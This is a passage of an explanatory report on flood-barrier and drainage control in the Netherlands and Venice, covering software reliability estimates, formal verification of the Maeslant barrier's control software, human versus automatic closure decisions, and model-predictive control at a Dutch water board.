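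Testing can provide only limited evidence of BOS's reliability. To show with 95% confidence that BOS meets its limit of 1 failure to close in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, which would take 2,500 years at one test a month. Twenty-nine years of monthly tests without a failure would show, with the same confidence, only that the chance of failure is below about 1 in 115.

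Rijkswaterstaat estimates software failure in the fault tree with a method called TDT, which sorts software into reliability classes and assigns each class a failure probability. The dock-door software is the largest source of failure in the tree, and moving it up one class lowers the total failure probability by a fifth. The motherboard then becomes one of the weakest points, so a poor estimate for the software could lead Rijkswaterstaat to spend money on the wrong part.

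Waasdorp considers TDT outdated and prefers TOPAAS, a newer method that Rijkswaterstaat already uses elsewhere. He cites the criticism that TDT gives unreliable estimates, but this comes from the 2011 report that presented TOPAAS, so the critics had their own method to recommend. He did not recalculate the tree with TOPAAS, and he changed the class only as a trial, so it remains unclear whether the official figure for software is too high or too low. Even with the better class, the automatic system's failure probability without intervention by the team would be 0.056, more than five times the limit.

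In a third approach, the state ICT advisers searched past incidents and found no errors in the programs under review. This is reassuring about routine operation, but much less so about rare combinations of faults in a severe storm, when the barrier has to work.

### The delayed replacement of BESW

The problems with BESW began with a renovation from 2009 to 2012. Two years later, Rijkswaterstaat found that it could not sufficiently demonstrate the renovated system's reliability, the minister told parliament in the 2019 letter. The agency had lost the evidence it needed for its calculation, which did not mean that the system was unreliable.

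Rijkswaterstaat took temporary measures, which independent experts reviewed before each storm season, and began to redesign the software in 2016. After delays, it restarted the project in 2019 and promised a system with demonstrable reliability before the 2021/2022 storm season. In September 2023 there was still no new system. Under a contract worth €24,995, the agency instead hired two extra members of the operational team for the storm seasons from October 2023 to April 2025, a period that included the December 2023 closure. Rijkswaterstaat's *Aankondiging van een wijziging meerjarig onderhoud van de stormvloedkeringen Maeslantkering en Hartelkering* (2023) states that the delay to BESW had increased the non-closure probability and that the extra staff were meant to compensate.

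Whether two more people can compensate depends on what limits the team. They should help if several pumps fail at once on opposite banks, but they may add little if the difficulty is understanding what BESW is doing, since they would be looking at the same screens. They also face the same storm as their colleagues. The notice does not include a calculation of how much the extra staff would lower the probability.

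By 2025, Rijkswaterstaat had tried several types of contract to replace BESW, the barrier's operating and control system, and all had failed. It partly blames a shortage of people with the right knowledge. It also admits that the present system does not meet legal requirements for machine safety and cybersecurity, and is so hard to maintain that improvements do not get made. Rijkswaterstaat's *Marktconsultatie inzake project Vervangen Bediening- en Besturingssysteem Maeslantkering (BESW)* (2025) adds that in 2030 the system will reach the end of its technical life and no longer meet the reliability requirements. Apart from small improvements, changes to what the software does will have to wait until after 2030.

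Companies that want the contract must first build part of the system to show that they can achieve the failure probability they offer. According to TenderNed, the Dutch government's procurement website, most of those consulted supported this but asked for clear definitions, especially of failure probability. Otherwise, bidders might differ on whether to count faults that staff can repair, and two identical systems could appear to differ several times over in reliability.

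The state ICT advisers also reviewed this project at the previous minister's request, according to 1848.nl. Rijkswaterstaat moved the start of the tender from February to September 2026, partly to use their findings, and still expected delivery in 2030.

A 2023 review of a sister project by Adviescollege ICT-toetsing shows the risks of reproducing old software in new software. Rijkswaterstaat planned to spend €32 million on new control systems for the Hartel barrier and the locomobile. The review found 92 open questions about how the existing programs worked, which only the source code could answer. For the locomobile, it was still unclear after more than a year which parts of the code the new supplier would be allowed to see. The test environment also did not match the reconstructed design, so tests could have missed differences in behaviour between the new software and the old.

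The minister accepted the advice and announced in Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Adviesrapport project BEST2DO* (2023) that Rijkswaterstaat would stop the tender and move the existing software to new hardware. There is no similarly easy solution for BESW, because Rijkswaterstaat says it can no longer replace the present system one for one.

### Proving what the software does

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a model of the software has a stated property in every situation the model covers, whereas a test shows what the software does in only one. They can complete the proof long before the software runs, while a shield checks each command during operation.

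The developers of BOS used two formal languages in the 1990s. They used Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, to describe what the system should do. They used Promela to model the messages it exchanges with other systems and check for errors such as two computers waiting for each other forever. Programmers then wrote the C++ code by hand from the Z description, with no proof that the code matched the description.

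Madlener and colleagues later examined that last step for one component, the part of BOS that determines whether the expected water level is too high and on which the decision to close depends. They translated its code into the language of PVS, a program that helps people construct and check proofs, and compared it with the Z description. Despite the careful specification, they found discrepancies, as Beers and colleagues report in their review of earlier work.

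#### A model of BESW

Beers and colleagues based their model of BESW on Rijkswaterstaat's detailed software design, which contains 15,000 lines of low-level control code that nobody had formally checked. They rewrote the design in about 5,000 lines of mCRL2, a language for describing systems whose parts operate at the same time. The model also covers manual control, test modes and failing equipment, and it has about 500 trillion possible states. Checking a million states per second would take almost 16 years, but the researchers' tools first simplify the model, and each proof took less than 40 minutes.

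They checked 40 properties. One was that the step of opening a dock door ends if and only if at least two of its three position sensors show that the door is open. A single faulty sensor therefore cannot make the closure continue before the door is open, or stop it once the door is open.

Thirty-six of the properties held immediately, and three more held after the researchers reworded them. Experts had deliberately made one of those three false to see whether the method would catch the error, and it did. The remaining property described a function from an outdated specification.

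Another reworded property concerned the step in which BESW brings the water in the dock to the level of the river before a dock door opens. The researchers had been asked to prove that this step ends once at least two gates in the door are open, but it actually ends when the levels are equal or a timer runs out. A team member who sees that the step has finished might therefore conclude that the levels are equal when only the timer has run out.

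The work also exposed a fault in the design. When some pumps break down, BESW can switch on more of the others than the electricity supply allows. An ordinary test would reveal this only if engineers happened to disable the right pumps at the right moment. The fault could also arise just when the team is busy with the broken pumps.

Beers and colleagues conclude that formal methods are more than capable of handling storm surge barriers. Two of them work for Rijkswaterstaat and one helped to develop mCRL2, so they are not neutral, but the pump fault is solid evidence that the method finds errors that matter. Visscher's earlier proof of the locomobile software also supports their conclusion. It exposed errors in the functional description that made four properties false, although some properties were too complex to check.

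#### Outside the proof

A proof about BESW covers only what BESW does after it receives a command. If the forecast is too low and BOS never gives the command, Rotterdam can flood even though all 40 properties hold. A proof of BOS would not rule this out either, because BOS could follow its rule perfectly with a wrong water level.

Beers and colleagues left out the notifications that BESW sends to human operators to keep the model small, so nobody has proved that a warning appears when a pump fails, or that it identifies the right pump. Yet the recovery actions in OPSCHEP can succeed only if the team notices and understands the fault.

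The researchers also replaced continuous water levels with a limited set of values, did not check every combination of failed pumps and valves, and left out the format of the messages between BOS and BESW. Their model lets BOS give commands only in a sensible order, so it cannot send a gate into the river while the dock door is shut, though the design document permits this. If the same restriction applies to manual commands, the proofs do not cover an operator who gives a command too early.

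A proof also does not provide a failure probability. If engineers correct the pump fault, the software becomes safer, but someone still has to judge how much to lower the software's failure probability in the fault tree.

Rijkswaterstaat keeps the model secret for national security reasons, so outsiders can read the 40 properties but cannot check them. Beers and colleagues suggest using the model as the specification for the new BESW. The company that wins the contract would then have to show that its code does what the model does. The programmers of BOS had departed from their own specification when they wrote the code.

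## The Eastern Scheldt and Venice barriers: people decide

Staff decide when to close the Eastern Scheldt barrier in Zeeland, with a computer as backup, which is the reverse of the arrangement at the Maeslant barrier. MOSE, the system of gates that protects Venice, also depends on people to order a closure. On 8 December 2020 the forecast was slightly too low, nobody gave the order, and the city flooded.

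### How the Eastern Scheldt team decides

The Dutch government planned to dam the Eastern Scheldt, but after public protest it built 62 movable steel gates instead, to save the estuary's tides and its mussel and oyster farms (Steenepoorte, *The storm surge barrier in the Eastern Scheldt*). A needless closure therefore mainly harms nature and fisheries, whereas at Rotterdam it mainly harms shipping.

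The team assembles when the forecast reaches 2.75 metres NAP at Roompot Buiten, a gauge on the sea side. It has about ten members, including decision-makers, operators and a design expert. Marc Walraven, a senior adviser, explains in Rijkswaterstaat's *Precision work on the Eastern Scheldt Barrier* (2025) that staff can tell 16 to 24 hours ahead that they may need to close the barrier. They compare the forecasts with local data and close it if they expect the water to rise above 3.00 metres with the gates open.

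Above that level, the team has little freedom over whether to close the barrier, but it chooses when. *De effecten van zeespiegelstijging en zandhonger op OS bijlagen*, a set of appendices on sea-level rise in the estuary, explains that staff time the closure to keep the water inside at about 1 metre NAP. When several high waters come in a row, they aim for 1 metre, then 2 metres, then 1 metre again, so that the waves do not keep striking the same strip of dike. The gates take 82 minutes to close, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Eastern Scheldt Barrier*, so the team has to start long before the sea peaks.

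The closing level does not account for waves inside the estuary. Verbruggen, de Jong and Mulder (2012), in *Rol van stormvloedkering voor lange termijn veiligheid en functiebehoud van Oosterschelde*, warn that waves could overload the dikes in a very severe storm at neap tide, even if the forecast water level stays below 3 metres. The rule may also close the barrier too often, as *De effecten van zeespiegelstijging en zandhonger op OS* reports that a rule accounting for conditions at the dikes could require up to eight times fewer closures.

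People can also close the barrier for reasons its rule does not cover. In September 1998, after extreme rain, staff closed it at the request of the regional water board so that pumping stations could drain the land around Breda. A computer following the storm rule would have left the gates open. Deltares writes that the closure led to a dispute between authorities, because the barrier was supposed to close only against storm surges.

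### An emergency system that needs no forecast

The emergency closing system lowers the gates if they are still open when the sea at Roompot Buiten reaches 3.00 metres. It needs neither a forecast nor anyone at the barrier, so it can act even if the forecast was too low, the alarm never reached the team, or the team made a mistake. CGI (2016), which built the present system, writes that it takes over when people can no longer close the barrier or do not want to. If a team kept the gates open because the forecast was 2.90 metres, the system could still close them once the water reached 3.00 metres.

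On each side of the barrier, three sensors report the water level every ten seconds. Separate subsystems work in parallel on different types of hardware, with duplicated power supplies. CGI describes the design as a double "one out of two" arrangement, which generally means that either of two channels can trigger a closure. If each channel failed once in 100 times, and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000, which is also the limit the system has to meet for failing to close the barrier. But either channel could also close the gates by mistake.

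The emergency system is not fully independent of the team's normal controls. CGI writes that the same system coordinates the gates' movement when the team orders a closure. Emergency and team-ordered closures also use the same gates and hydraulic cylinders.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that the team fails once in 100 closures and the emergency system once in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the barrier stays open once in a million closures. Now add a shared control fault that stops both routes once in 20,000 closures:

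0.01 × 0.0001 + 0.00005 = 0.000051

The barrier is now about 50 times more likely to stay open, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shared fault. A single jammed gate is less serious, because the engineers designed the seabed protection to withstand the current through one open gate.

Rijkswaterstaat says the barrier has never needed the emergency system. This is reassuring about the team, but it means no real storm has tested whether the computer would take over correctly.

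### What the proofs cover

Computer scientists checked the logic of the emergency system before CGI's version entered service in 2003. Van der Meulen and Clement (1998) worked on the system's specification in *Formal Methods in the Specification of the Emergency Closing System*. Beers and colleagues report that the procedure for deciding to close the barrier was verified with the proof program HOL90. The verification therefore did not cover the machinery that carries out the decision.

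A separate study gives more detail. Stephan, Rock and Brodski (2000), in *Modelling, Specification and Verification of an Emergency Closing System*, started from a requirements document with a design in words and diagrams and built a formal model of it. They proved several properties, including these two:

- The signals to open and to close the barrier are never on at the same time.
- If the water levels become dangerous, the closing signal comes on at the next step of the model's clock and stays on for at least a set time.

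Like BESW's check of the dock doors, the model requires at least two of three inputs to agree. The design is also fail-safe, because a drop in a signal triggers closure, so a broken connection should close the barrier. Closing is less clearly the safe choice at the Maeslant barrier, where it blocks the Rhine's flow to the sea.

The second proof depends on assumptions about the system's surroundings. The model leaves out physical units such as metres and seconds, and it assumes that the computer reacts instantly. Stephan and colleagues therefore did not prove that 3.00 metres is the right trigger, or that gates needing 82 minutes to close will be down in time.

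### The closure of December 2023

During storm Pia, the team received an automatic message at 10:11 on 21 December, nine hours after BOS had paged the Maeslant team. The message predicted a peak of 3.20 metres at about 21:50, while the forecasters in Lelystad expected 3.10 metres at Roompot Buiten. The sea peaked at 3.27 metres at 21:00, 50 minutes earlier than predicted. If staff had timed the closure by counting back from 21:50, they would have lost 50 of the 82 minutes they needed to lower the gates.

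It was hard to tell when the barrier could reopen. The sea outside first has to fall to the level inside, because a strong current through the openings could damage the seabed protection. The team was aiming for a level of only 1 metre inside, and the storm was keeping the following low tide unusually high. Zijderveld and colleagues report that it was uncertain for quite a long time whether the sea would fall far enough. If it did not, the gates would have to stay shut until after the next high water, at about 10:00 the following morning.

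A higher level inside would have made reopening easier but left less room below the tops of the dikes. The team also had to consider whether the barrier might be needed for another half day and how long the estuary could go without a tide. In the end, the sea fell slightly below the water inside, and the gates opened at equal levels as usual.

A computer could compare the two gauges and open the gates at the right moment as well as a person could, but preparing for both outcomes while the forecast was unclear took judgement. Software could help with this by showing, for each choice of water level inside the barrier, how likely the sea was to fall far enough.

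### Would automatic closure have been better in Zeeland?

A computer using the same forecasts would also have closed the barrier in December 2023, because both forecasts were above 3.00 metres. The emergency system would have acted much later. If the sea had risen like an ordinary tide there, with a range of 2.7 metres, it would have passed 3.00 metres about 75 minutes before the peak. The slowest gate would have reached the bottom a few minutes after the peak, with far more than 1 metre of water already inside.

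This may be one reason Rijkswaterstaat rejected automatic closure as the normal method. Verbruggen and colleagues write that always closing automatically was possible but made the chance of flooding too high, so the agency chose to close the barrier by hand and keep the computer running in parallel. Their finding applies to this automatic system, whereas a forecast-based computer like BOS could close a barrier as early as the team.

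The team gets more practice than the Maeslant team. The Eastern Scheldt barrier closes against a storm about once a year on average, and it closed six times in 1990. Staff also hold several trial closures a year, at the turn of the tide to avoid disturbing the estuary. Rijkswaterstaat quotes Walraven as saying that a real closure is an ideal chance to gain experience in storm conditions. The argument that people cannot keep up their skills is therefore weaker here than at the Maeslant barrier.

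### From tide forecast to raised gates in Venice

MOSE has 78 independent gates in four barriers that close the three inlets between the Adriatic and the Venetian lagoon, as Busolin describes. The gates normally lie on the seabed, full of water. Operators raise them by blowing in air, which makes them float up on their hinges. The system began test operation in October 2020, according to Mel (2021).

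Venice's tide centre, the national environmental institute ISPRA and the marine institute CNR-ISMAR prepare the tide forecast together. Their specialists compare weather and sea models and agree on a likely range for each high water. In 2020, the national government, not the city, decided whether to raise the gates. The building consortium, Consorzio Venezia Nuova, was responsible for the works on the government's behalf, according to ANSA's *Venice's MOSE to be raised for 1st time at night* (2020).

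During the test phase, MOSE rose when the forecast was 130 centimetres, and the alert went out 48 hours ahead, according to Cinzia Zincone, who headed the regional public works office and spoke to the news site Blitz Quotidiano. Venice measures these heights from its own reference level, not from NAP. The long notice was partly for shipping, according to Water News Europe's *Venice flooded again due to failing procedure* (2020), although the designers intended the gates to rise within 30 minutes.

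Tides below the threshold could still flood much of Venice. CNN reports that almost half of the city is under water at 130 centimetres, compared with 12% at 110. The plan was to lower the threshold to 110 once the city authorities took charge.

### 8 December 2020

On 7 December the three institutes predicted a high water of 120 to 130 centimetres at 15:10 the next day. Small low-pressure systems were crossing the Mediterranean, and even short-range forecasts could easily miss details that affect the tide. Comune di Venezia's *Convocazione del tavolo tecnico per le previsioni di marea a Venezia* (2020), the official bulletin, therefore added that the water could exceed 130 centimetres.

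The water reached 138 centimetres according to CNN and Blitz Quotidiano, or 137 according to AFP's *Venice under water as complex dam system fails to activate* (2020). Water News Europe gives 145 centimetres and dates the flood to 9 December, which does not match the other reports.

The table compares these events with the 48-hour rule. The two estimated times assume that the water rose about a metre in six hours, followed the smooth curve of an ordinary tide, and peaked at the forecast time.

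| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December | Forecasters warn that the models disagree, especially from 6 December onwards |
| 6 December, about 15:00 | Latest time for an alert 48 hours ahead |
| 7 December | The institutes forecast 120 to 130 centimetres and do not rule out more |
| 8 December, 12:00 | The forecasters are due to meet again |
| About 13:00 (estimate) | The water passes 110 centimetres |
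| About 14:00 (estimate) | The water passes 130 centimetres |
| Afternoon, forecast for 15:10 | The water peaks at about 138 centimetres |

The deadline for a regular alert fell a day before the 7 December forecast, in a period for which Comune di Venezia (2020) had already warned of high uncertainty. A day before the flood, officials could see that the water might pass the threshold, but they could not be certain until it did, at about 14:00 on this estimate. By then, the gates could have done little, because they took half an hour to rise. To have them up before the water passed 110 centimetres, someone would have had to start raising them at about 12:30, half an hour after the forecasters were due to meet.

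The water damaged St Mark's Basilica. *A dramatic situation at San Marco* (Vitucci, 2020) quotes the basilica's chief lay administrator, Carlo Alberto Tesserin, who had been asking for months for temporary glass screens around the building. The project had stalled in February. The screens could have protected the basilica whatever officials decided about MOSE.

Vitucci also quotes the politician Pier Paolo Baretta as saying that "the forecasts were wrong". The peak was 8 centimetres above the top of the predicted range and 13 above its middle. At the Eastern Scheldt in 2023, the forecast from Lelystad was 17 centimetres too low, but this did no harm because the forecast was already above the closing level. The error in Venice was smaller, but the forecast was below the closing threshold and the water rose above it. The bulletin had warned that this could happen, but the closing rule made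 no allowance for that warning.

### What a computer would have done in Venice

A computer that applied the 130-centimetre rule to the middle of the forecast range would also have left the gates down, so automation would have helped only with a different rule.

One possibility is to act on the chance of flooding instead of a single predicted level. Closing is worthwhile if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the water passes the harmful level, L is the damage a closure would prevent, and C is the cost of closing. Suppose that the forecast for 8 December had a middle value of 125 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5. The chance of exceeding 130 is then:

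p = Φ((125 − 130) / 5) ≈ 0.16

Closing would have been worthwhile if the flood damage was more than about six times the cost to the port and the operators. People could apply this rule as well as a computer, but someone would have to estimate the damage and the cost beforehand.

The same rule might not have closed the gates on 16 October 2020. ISPRA's *Analisi ex post dell'evento mareale a Venezia del 16 ottobre 2020* (2020) reports that the forecast that day was 115 to 125 centimetres, with 130 possible, and that the water stayed just under 120. With a middle value of 120 and the same standard deviation, the chance of passing 130 was only about 2%. If the standard deviation was 10 centimetres, the chance was 16%, and a rule that closed the gates at that probability would have stopped shipping for a tide below the threshold.

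Closures could add up quickly if officials closed the inlets whenever the top of the forecast range reached the threshold. The bulletin of 7 December gave ranges reaching 130 centimetres for three successive days, and officials following that rule would have closed the inlets on all three.

The other possibility is an emergency system like the one in Zeeland, which acts on the measured level. On the same assumptions about the tide, and ignoring any effect of the gates until they are fully up, its benefit would have depended heavily on the trigger:

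| Trigger | Water level when the gates are up | Reduction from 138 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 130 cm | About 135 cm | About 3 cm |
| 110 cm | About 121 cm | About 17 cm |

A trigger at 130 centimetres would have made almost no difference, while one at 110 might have kept much of the city dry. The tide also reaches the inlets before it reaches the city, so engineers would have to choose the gauge and the trigger carefully.

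A mistaken forecast could not have made such a system close the inlets, but ships would have had almost no warning. A gate could start to rise while a vessel was above it. The port would need to clear the inlets whenever a closure became possible, or the computer would need a reliable way to check for ships before moving the gates. Clearing the inlets would bring back some of the disruption that the 130-centimetre threshold was meant to avoid, and checking for ships would add another way for the closure to fail.

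### Venice after the flood

Officials departed from the threshold within hours. Blitz Quotidiano reports that the gates rose that night for a forecast tide of 125 to 130 centimetres, after staying down in the afternoon on much the same forecast. If the order came after the flood, the port had at most about 16 hours' notice before the morning high water, instead of 48. Much of the notice period was therefore procedural, and people could shorten it when they had a strong enough reason.

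Lowering the threshold to 110 centimetres, as planned, would do more to prevent a repeat than deciding faster at 130. A forecast of 120 to 130 would be well above the new threshold, and the gates would stay down for a tide of 138 only if the forecast were at least 28 centimetres too low. A missed tide just above 110 would also flood far less of the city. The drawback is more frequent closures, including for tides like the one of 16 October.

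By December 2022, MOSE was closing for tides below the old threshold. On 16 December the sea reached 117 centimetres at a research platform in the Adriatic and 126 to 128 at the inlets, but only 82 in the historic centre, according to ANSA's *Maltempo Venezia si alza Mose e contiene marea a 82 cm* (2022). The tide centre predicted 105 centimetres for the next day, and officials planned no closure, although St Mark's Square, the lowest part of the city, floods at about a metre.

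## Model-predictive control in a Dutch water board

A Dutch water board, the public body that manages a region's water, has to set dozens of pumps and gates at once and keep revising the settings, whereas staff at a storm surge barrier mainly decide whether and when to close it. Noorderzijlvest, a water board in the north of the country, chooses its settings with model-predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller simulates the coming hours or days, finds the best series of settings, applies the first one and repeats the calculation with new data. Operators can reject a setting or change the aims the controller uses to calculate it.

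### Draining Noorderzijlvest

The water board, Waterschap Noorderzijlvest, covers 1,440 square kilometres. Its *Watersysteem Noorderzijlvest* (2024) lists about 150 pumping stations, 500 weirs, 400 inlets and 2,500 kilometres of main watercourses. In the polders, which lie too low to drain by themselves, small pumps lift water from the ditches into higher canals. The two largest pumping stations move water on to the Lauwersmeer, an artificial lake from which sluices release it into the sea at low tide. Two other stations stand in the sea dike, so the tide affects them directly.

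Engineers first tried MPC at the Noorderzijlvest water board in 2012. *Practical application of drainage system control by using MPC in Noorderzijlvest* (Van Heeringen, Gooijer and Schwanenberg, 2013) describes a controller that made a new five-day plan every hour. It operated 127 pumps and gates in 17 groups, called "aggregated structures", each of which the software treated as one structure. In tests on a detailed computer model of the canals, pumping cost 7 to 35% less than under the existing control, depending on the part of the system, and flood peaks were significantly lower. The real savings could be smaller because pumps can clog or break down, and a simulation includes such failures only if someone programs them in.

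By 2014 the system covered 34 aggregated structures. *Model Predictive Control application for real time operation of controlled structures* (van Heeringen, Gooijer and colleagues, 2015) reports that a year later the water board was using it every day. The software could support the staff or send its settings directly to the structures. *Vorhersage- und modellbasierter Betrieb von küstennahen Schöpfwerken in den Niederlanden* (Becker, Domhof and colleagues, 2021) describes its output as a recommendation. Neither paper states how often settings reach the pumps without a person's approval, and the water board may have changed the arrangement since.

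The software is called BOS, like the computer at the Maeslant barrier. It counts as an advisory system if its settings go to a person, and as automatic control if they go straight to the telemetry, the data link that operates pumps and gates remotely. In *RTC Tools*, a presentation on the optimisation software that Noorderzijlvest uses, Pothof and Miltenburg (2018) list this choice among the questions about how operators stay in control.

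### How the controller makes a plan

The controller first estimates the present state of the water system. A simple way to do this for one water level is:

x = x₀ + K × (y − x₀)

Here x₀ is the level the model predicted for this moment, y is the measured level, and K is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the measurement counts. If the model predicted 2 centimetres above target, the gauge shows 4, and K is 0.5, then the estimate is 3 centimetres above target.

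The Noorderzijlvest pilot used a low-pass filter, which damps sudden jumps in the data. In *Flood control of the Demer by using Model Predictive Control*, Breckpot, Agudelo and colleagues (2013) used a more elaborate method for a Belgian river, a Kalman filter, which estimates the levels along the whole river from a few gauges. A stuck gauge can mislead either method.

The next ingredient is the inflow. The software at Noorderzijlvest reads rain forecasts from Dutch, European and American weather services, and a model of the land converts them into water reaching the canals. A water-balance model then predicts the level for any series of pump settings:

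h(k+1) = h(k) + (Δt / A) × [F(k) − q(k)]

Here h(k) is the water level at step k, Δt the length of a step, A the surface area of the canal, F(k) the inflow and q(k) the discharge. *Situation and Ordering based Control of Drainage of a Group of Polders* (Van Nooijen, Kolechkina and colleagues, 2024) uses an equation of this form for a whole canal network, with one representative water level. Noorderzijlvest's model calculates levels at many points, but it is much less detailed than the water board's flood-forecasting model because the controller has to compare many possible plans quickly.

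To compare them, the controller gives each plan a cost. Van Heeringen (2023), in *Minicollege RTC-Tools*, describes this as minimising penalty points. A simple cost function for one canal could be:

J = Σ [w₁ × e(k)² + w₂ × p(k) × q(k) + w₃ × |q(k) − q(k−1)|]

The sum covers every step up to the horizon, which is how far ahead the controller plans. The first term penalises water levels outside the permitted band, where e(k) is the distance from that band. The second is the cost of pumping, where p(k) is the price per cubic metre, and the third penalises changes in the pump setting. The objective weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the relative importance of these aims.

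The plan also has to respect constraints:

0 ≤ q(k) ≤ q_max(k)

A pump's maximum flow falls when a unit is out of service, and a drainage gate's maximum flow is zero while the sea is higher than the canal. Limits on water levels need more care because in extreme rain there may be no plan that keeps every level below its limit. A controller with strict limits would then find no solution just when the operators need one. Breckpot and colleagues avoid this by letting a level exceed its limit but penalising the excess heavily.

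The controller finds the optimal plan but applies only the first setting for each structure. With one setting per hour and a five-day horizon, a plan contains 120 settings for each structure, and an hour later the controller recalculates the other 119. Frequent recalculation corrects many errors, but it also means that the controller will never carry out most of the plan on an operator's screen exactly as shown.

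### A canal before heavy rain

Suppose a canal has a surface area of 2 square kilometres and can discharge 30 cubic metres per second. The inflow is 5 cubic metres per second now and is forecast to rise to 50 for four hours. The canal is at its target level and is allowed to rise 5 centimetres above it or fall 10 centimetres below it.

During the rain, more water enters than the canal can discharge:

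(50 − 30) × 4 × 3,600 = 288,000 m³

288,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.144 m

Without preparation, the level rises by 14.4 centimetres. The permitted 5 centimetres can hold 100,000 cubic metres, so the other 188,000 must leave before the rain. At full discharge the canal loses 25 cubic metres per second, because 5 are still coming in:

188,000 / 25 = 7,520 seconds ≈ 2.1 hours

Draining for 2.1 hours takes the canal 9.4 centimetres below target, just within its lower limit, and the rain then raises it to 5 centimetres above target. If draining starts only one hour before the rain, 90,000 cubic metres leave by the time it begins, and the level ends up 9.9 centimetres above target.

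The plan depends heavily on the forecast:

| Forecast inflow for four hours | Rise without preparation | Water to drain first | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m³/s | 3.6 cm | None | None |
| 40 m³/s | 7.2 cm | 44,000 m³ | 29 minutes |
| 50 m³/s | 14.4 cm | 188,000 m³ | 2.1 hours |
| 60 m³/s | 21.6 cm | 332,000 m³ | 3.7 hours |

Reducing the forecast inflow by a fifth, from 50 to 40 cubic metres per second, cuts the volume to drain by more than three quarters. At a forecast inflow of 60, draining enough would take the canal 16.6 centimetres below target, which is past the lower limit, so even the best possible plan leaves it 11.6 centimetres too high.

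If the forecast is 50 and no rain comes, the canal ends up 9.4 centimetres too low. With the pumps off and the normal inflow of 5 cubic metres per second, refilling it takes 10.4 hours. In a dry period with a tenth of that inflow, it would take more than four days, and farmers might need the lost water for irrigation. The water board could let in water from elsewhere, if there is any to spare.

An operator who doubts the forecast has little time to check it. If the heavy rain first appears in the forecast three hours before it falls, the operator has about 55 minutes before draining has to start. After that, every ten minutes of delay adds 0.75 centimetres to the peak water level. But after an hour of needless draining, the canal takes five hours to refill. If the operator does nothing, the canal rises 14.4 centimetres under an advisory system, whereas an automatic system starts draining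 it.

One way to deal with doubt is to include it in the plan. Castelletti and colleagues distinguish robust MPC, which prepares for the worst case, from stochastic MPC, which can accept a small, fixed chance of breaking a limit:

P(h ≤ 5 cm) ≥ 0.9

Suppose the forecast inflow is 40 cubic metres per second with a standard deviation of 5. A controller that ignores the uncertainty drains 44,000 cubic metres and has an even chance of exceeding the limit. To be 90% sure of staying within it, the controller has to prepare for an inflow of about 46.4 cubic metres per second by draining about 136,000 cubic metres, starting an hour and a half ahead. The operators would then have to accept low water more often for rain that turns out to be moderate.

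### What the weights decide

In the canal example, the controller had to keep the rise within 5 centimetres. If that limit is soft, the result depends on the weights. Suppose that the controller compares only the peak and the lowest level before the rain:

J = a × (14.4 − d − 5)² + b × d²

Here d is the number of centimetres by which the controller lowers the canal, a is the weight on water above the limit, and b is the weight on water below target. The cost is lowest when:

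d = 9.4 × a / (a + b)

When high and low water are weighted equally, the controller lowers the canal by 4.7 centimetres and the peak is 9.7 centimetres. When high water counts nine times as much as low water, it lowers the canal by 8.5 centimetres and the peak is 5.9 centimetres. The forecast and pumps are the same in both cases, and each plan is optimal for its weights.

Weights can also determine which land floods. *Coordinated management of reservoirs*, a simulation study of a Dutch polder with rainwater basins, found that fewer polder sections failed when the weights favoured the sections over the basins. An operator who changes such a weight during a storm is choosing which places and people to protect, although the screen shows only a number. A water board's elected members and its representatives of farmers and nature reserves could settle the main priorities beforehand.

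At Noorderzijlvest, operators can change the priorities of the aims and the permitted band for the water level. Becker and colleagues describe several competing aims: keeping the level within its band, keeping pumping costs low, and preferably running stations during working hours. In one plan for Spijksterpompen, a pumping station in the sea dike, the pumps run at low tide but not on Sunday night. An operator who did not know about the working-hours aim could see idle pumps at a favourable tide and suspect a fault.

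Pothof and Miltenburg therefore recommend showing operators which aims and limits determine the current plan. They also advise involving operators in building the model and ranking its aims. This should help operators tell a surprising but deliberate setting from a mistake, though the presentation includes no test of this.

### Fixing a setting or switching to local control

Operators can also fix the setting of one structure and let the controller plan the rest around it. Pothof and Miltenburg suggest that water boards introducing MPC start this way, with operators imposing the settings they want and then giving the software more freedom as they come to trust it.

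A fixed setting can affect other parts of the plan. If an operator limits the canal's discharge to 15 cubic metres per second before the rain, draining 188,000 cubic metres takes 5.2 hours instead of 2.1. With enough notice, the controller can start draining earlier. If the operator sets the limit only when draining is due to start, the peak reaches 10.6 centimetres, even if the canal returns to full discharge as soon as the rain begins.

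The controller also needs correct data on which pumps are out of service. If a third of the capacity is missing and nobody has entered this in the software, the controller still starts draining 2.1 hours ahead, and the level rises to about 16 centimetres above target. With the correct capacity, it could start 3.7 hours ahead, drain the canal to its lower limit and keep the peak to 11.6 centimetres above target. Noorderzijlvest's software lets staff enter a lower capacity for a station during maintenance, but they have to remember to do it.

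An operator can intervene more drastically by switching to local control, in which equipment at the pumping station starts the pump at one water level and stops it at another. Local control needs no forecast, so it is a natural fallback when data are missing or the central computer fails, but it cannot prepare the canal for rain. Suppose the local equipment starts the pump when the canal rises to its target level, and an operator switches over after one hour of draining. The pump stops because the water is low and stays off until the rain has refilled the canal. The peak is then 13.0 centimetres, only 1.4 centimetres lower than with no preparation.

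If the operator instead held the canal at the level it had reached and returned to full discharge when the rain began, the peak would be 9.9 centimetres. Switching to "manual" or "local" on a control panel may therefore look like the cautious choice but be the worse one. To choose well, the operator needs to know what the local equipment will do next.

Staff can practise such choices on the Noorderzijlvest system by entering invented rainfall and comparing the results of different settings. The water board also uses the system's archive to train people who have never experienced a flood there.

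### Plans that change at every update

A controller that recalculates every hour may keep changing its plan, even when each plan is the best one for the latest forecast. Suppose the forecast inflow in the canal example is 50 cubic metres per second three hours before the rain, 40 an hour later and 50 again after another hour. The pumps start 2.1 hours ahead, drop back five minutes later and return to full capacity an hour before the rain. The peak is about 9.9 centimetres. An operator who checked the first plan carefully would have to repeat the check twice, and might reasonably conclude that the software was faulty.

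Frequent changes also affect people outside the control room. *Balancing operator's risk averseness in model predictive control* (Koo, Abraham and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reservoirs, points out that sudden changes in planned outflow make it harder for other flood agencies to predict conditions downstream. Moving spillway gates repeatedly also wears them out and creates more chances for human error.

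They add a penalty for departing from the previous plan:

J = Σ w(t) × |O_k(t) − O_k₋₁(t)|

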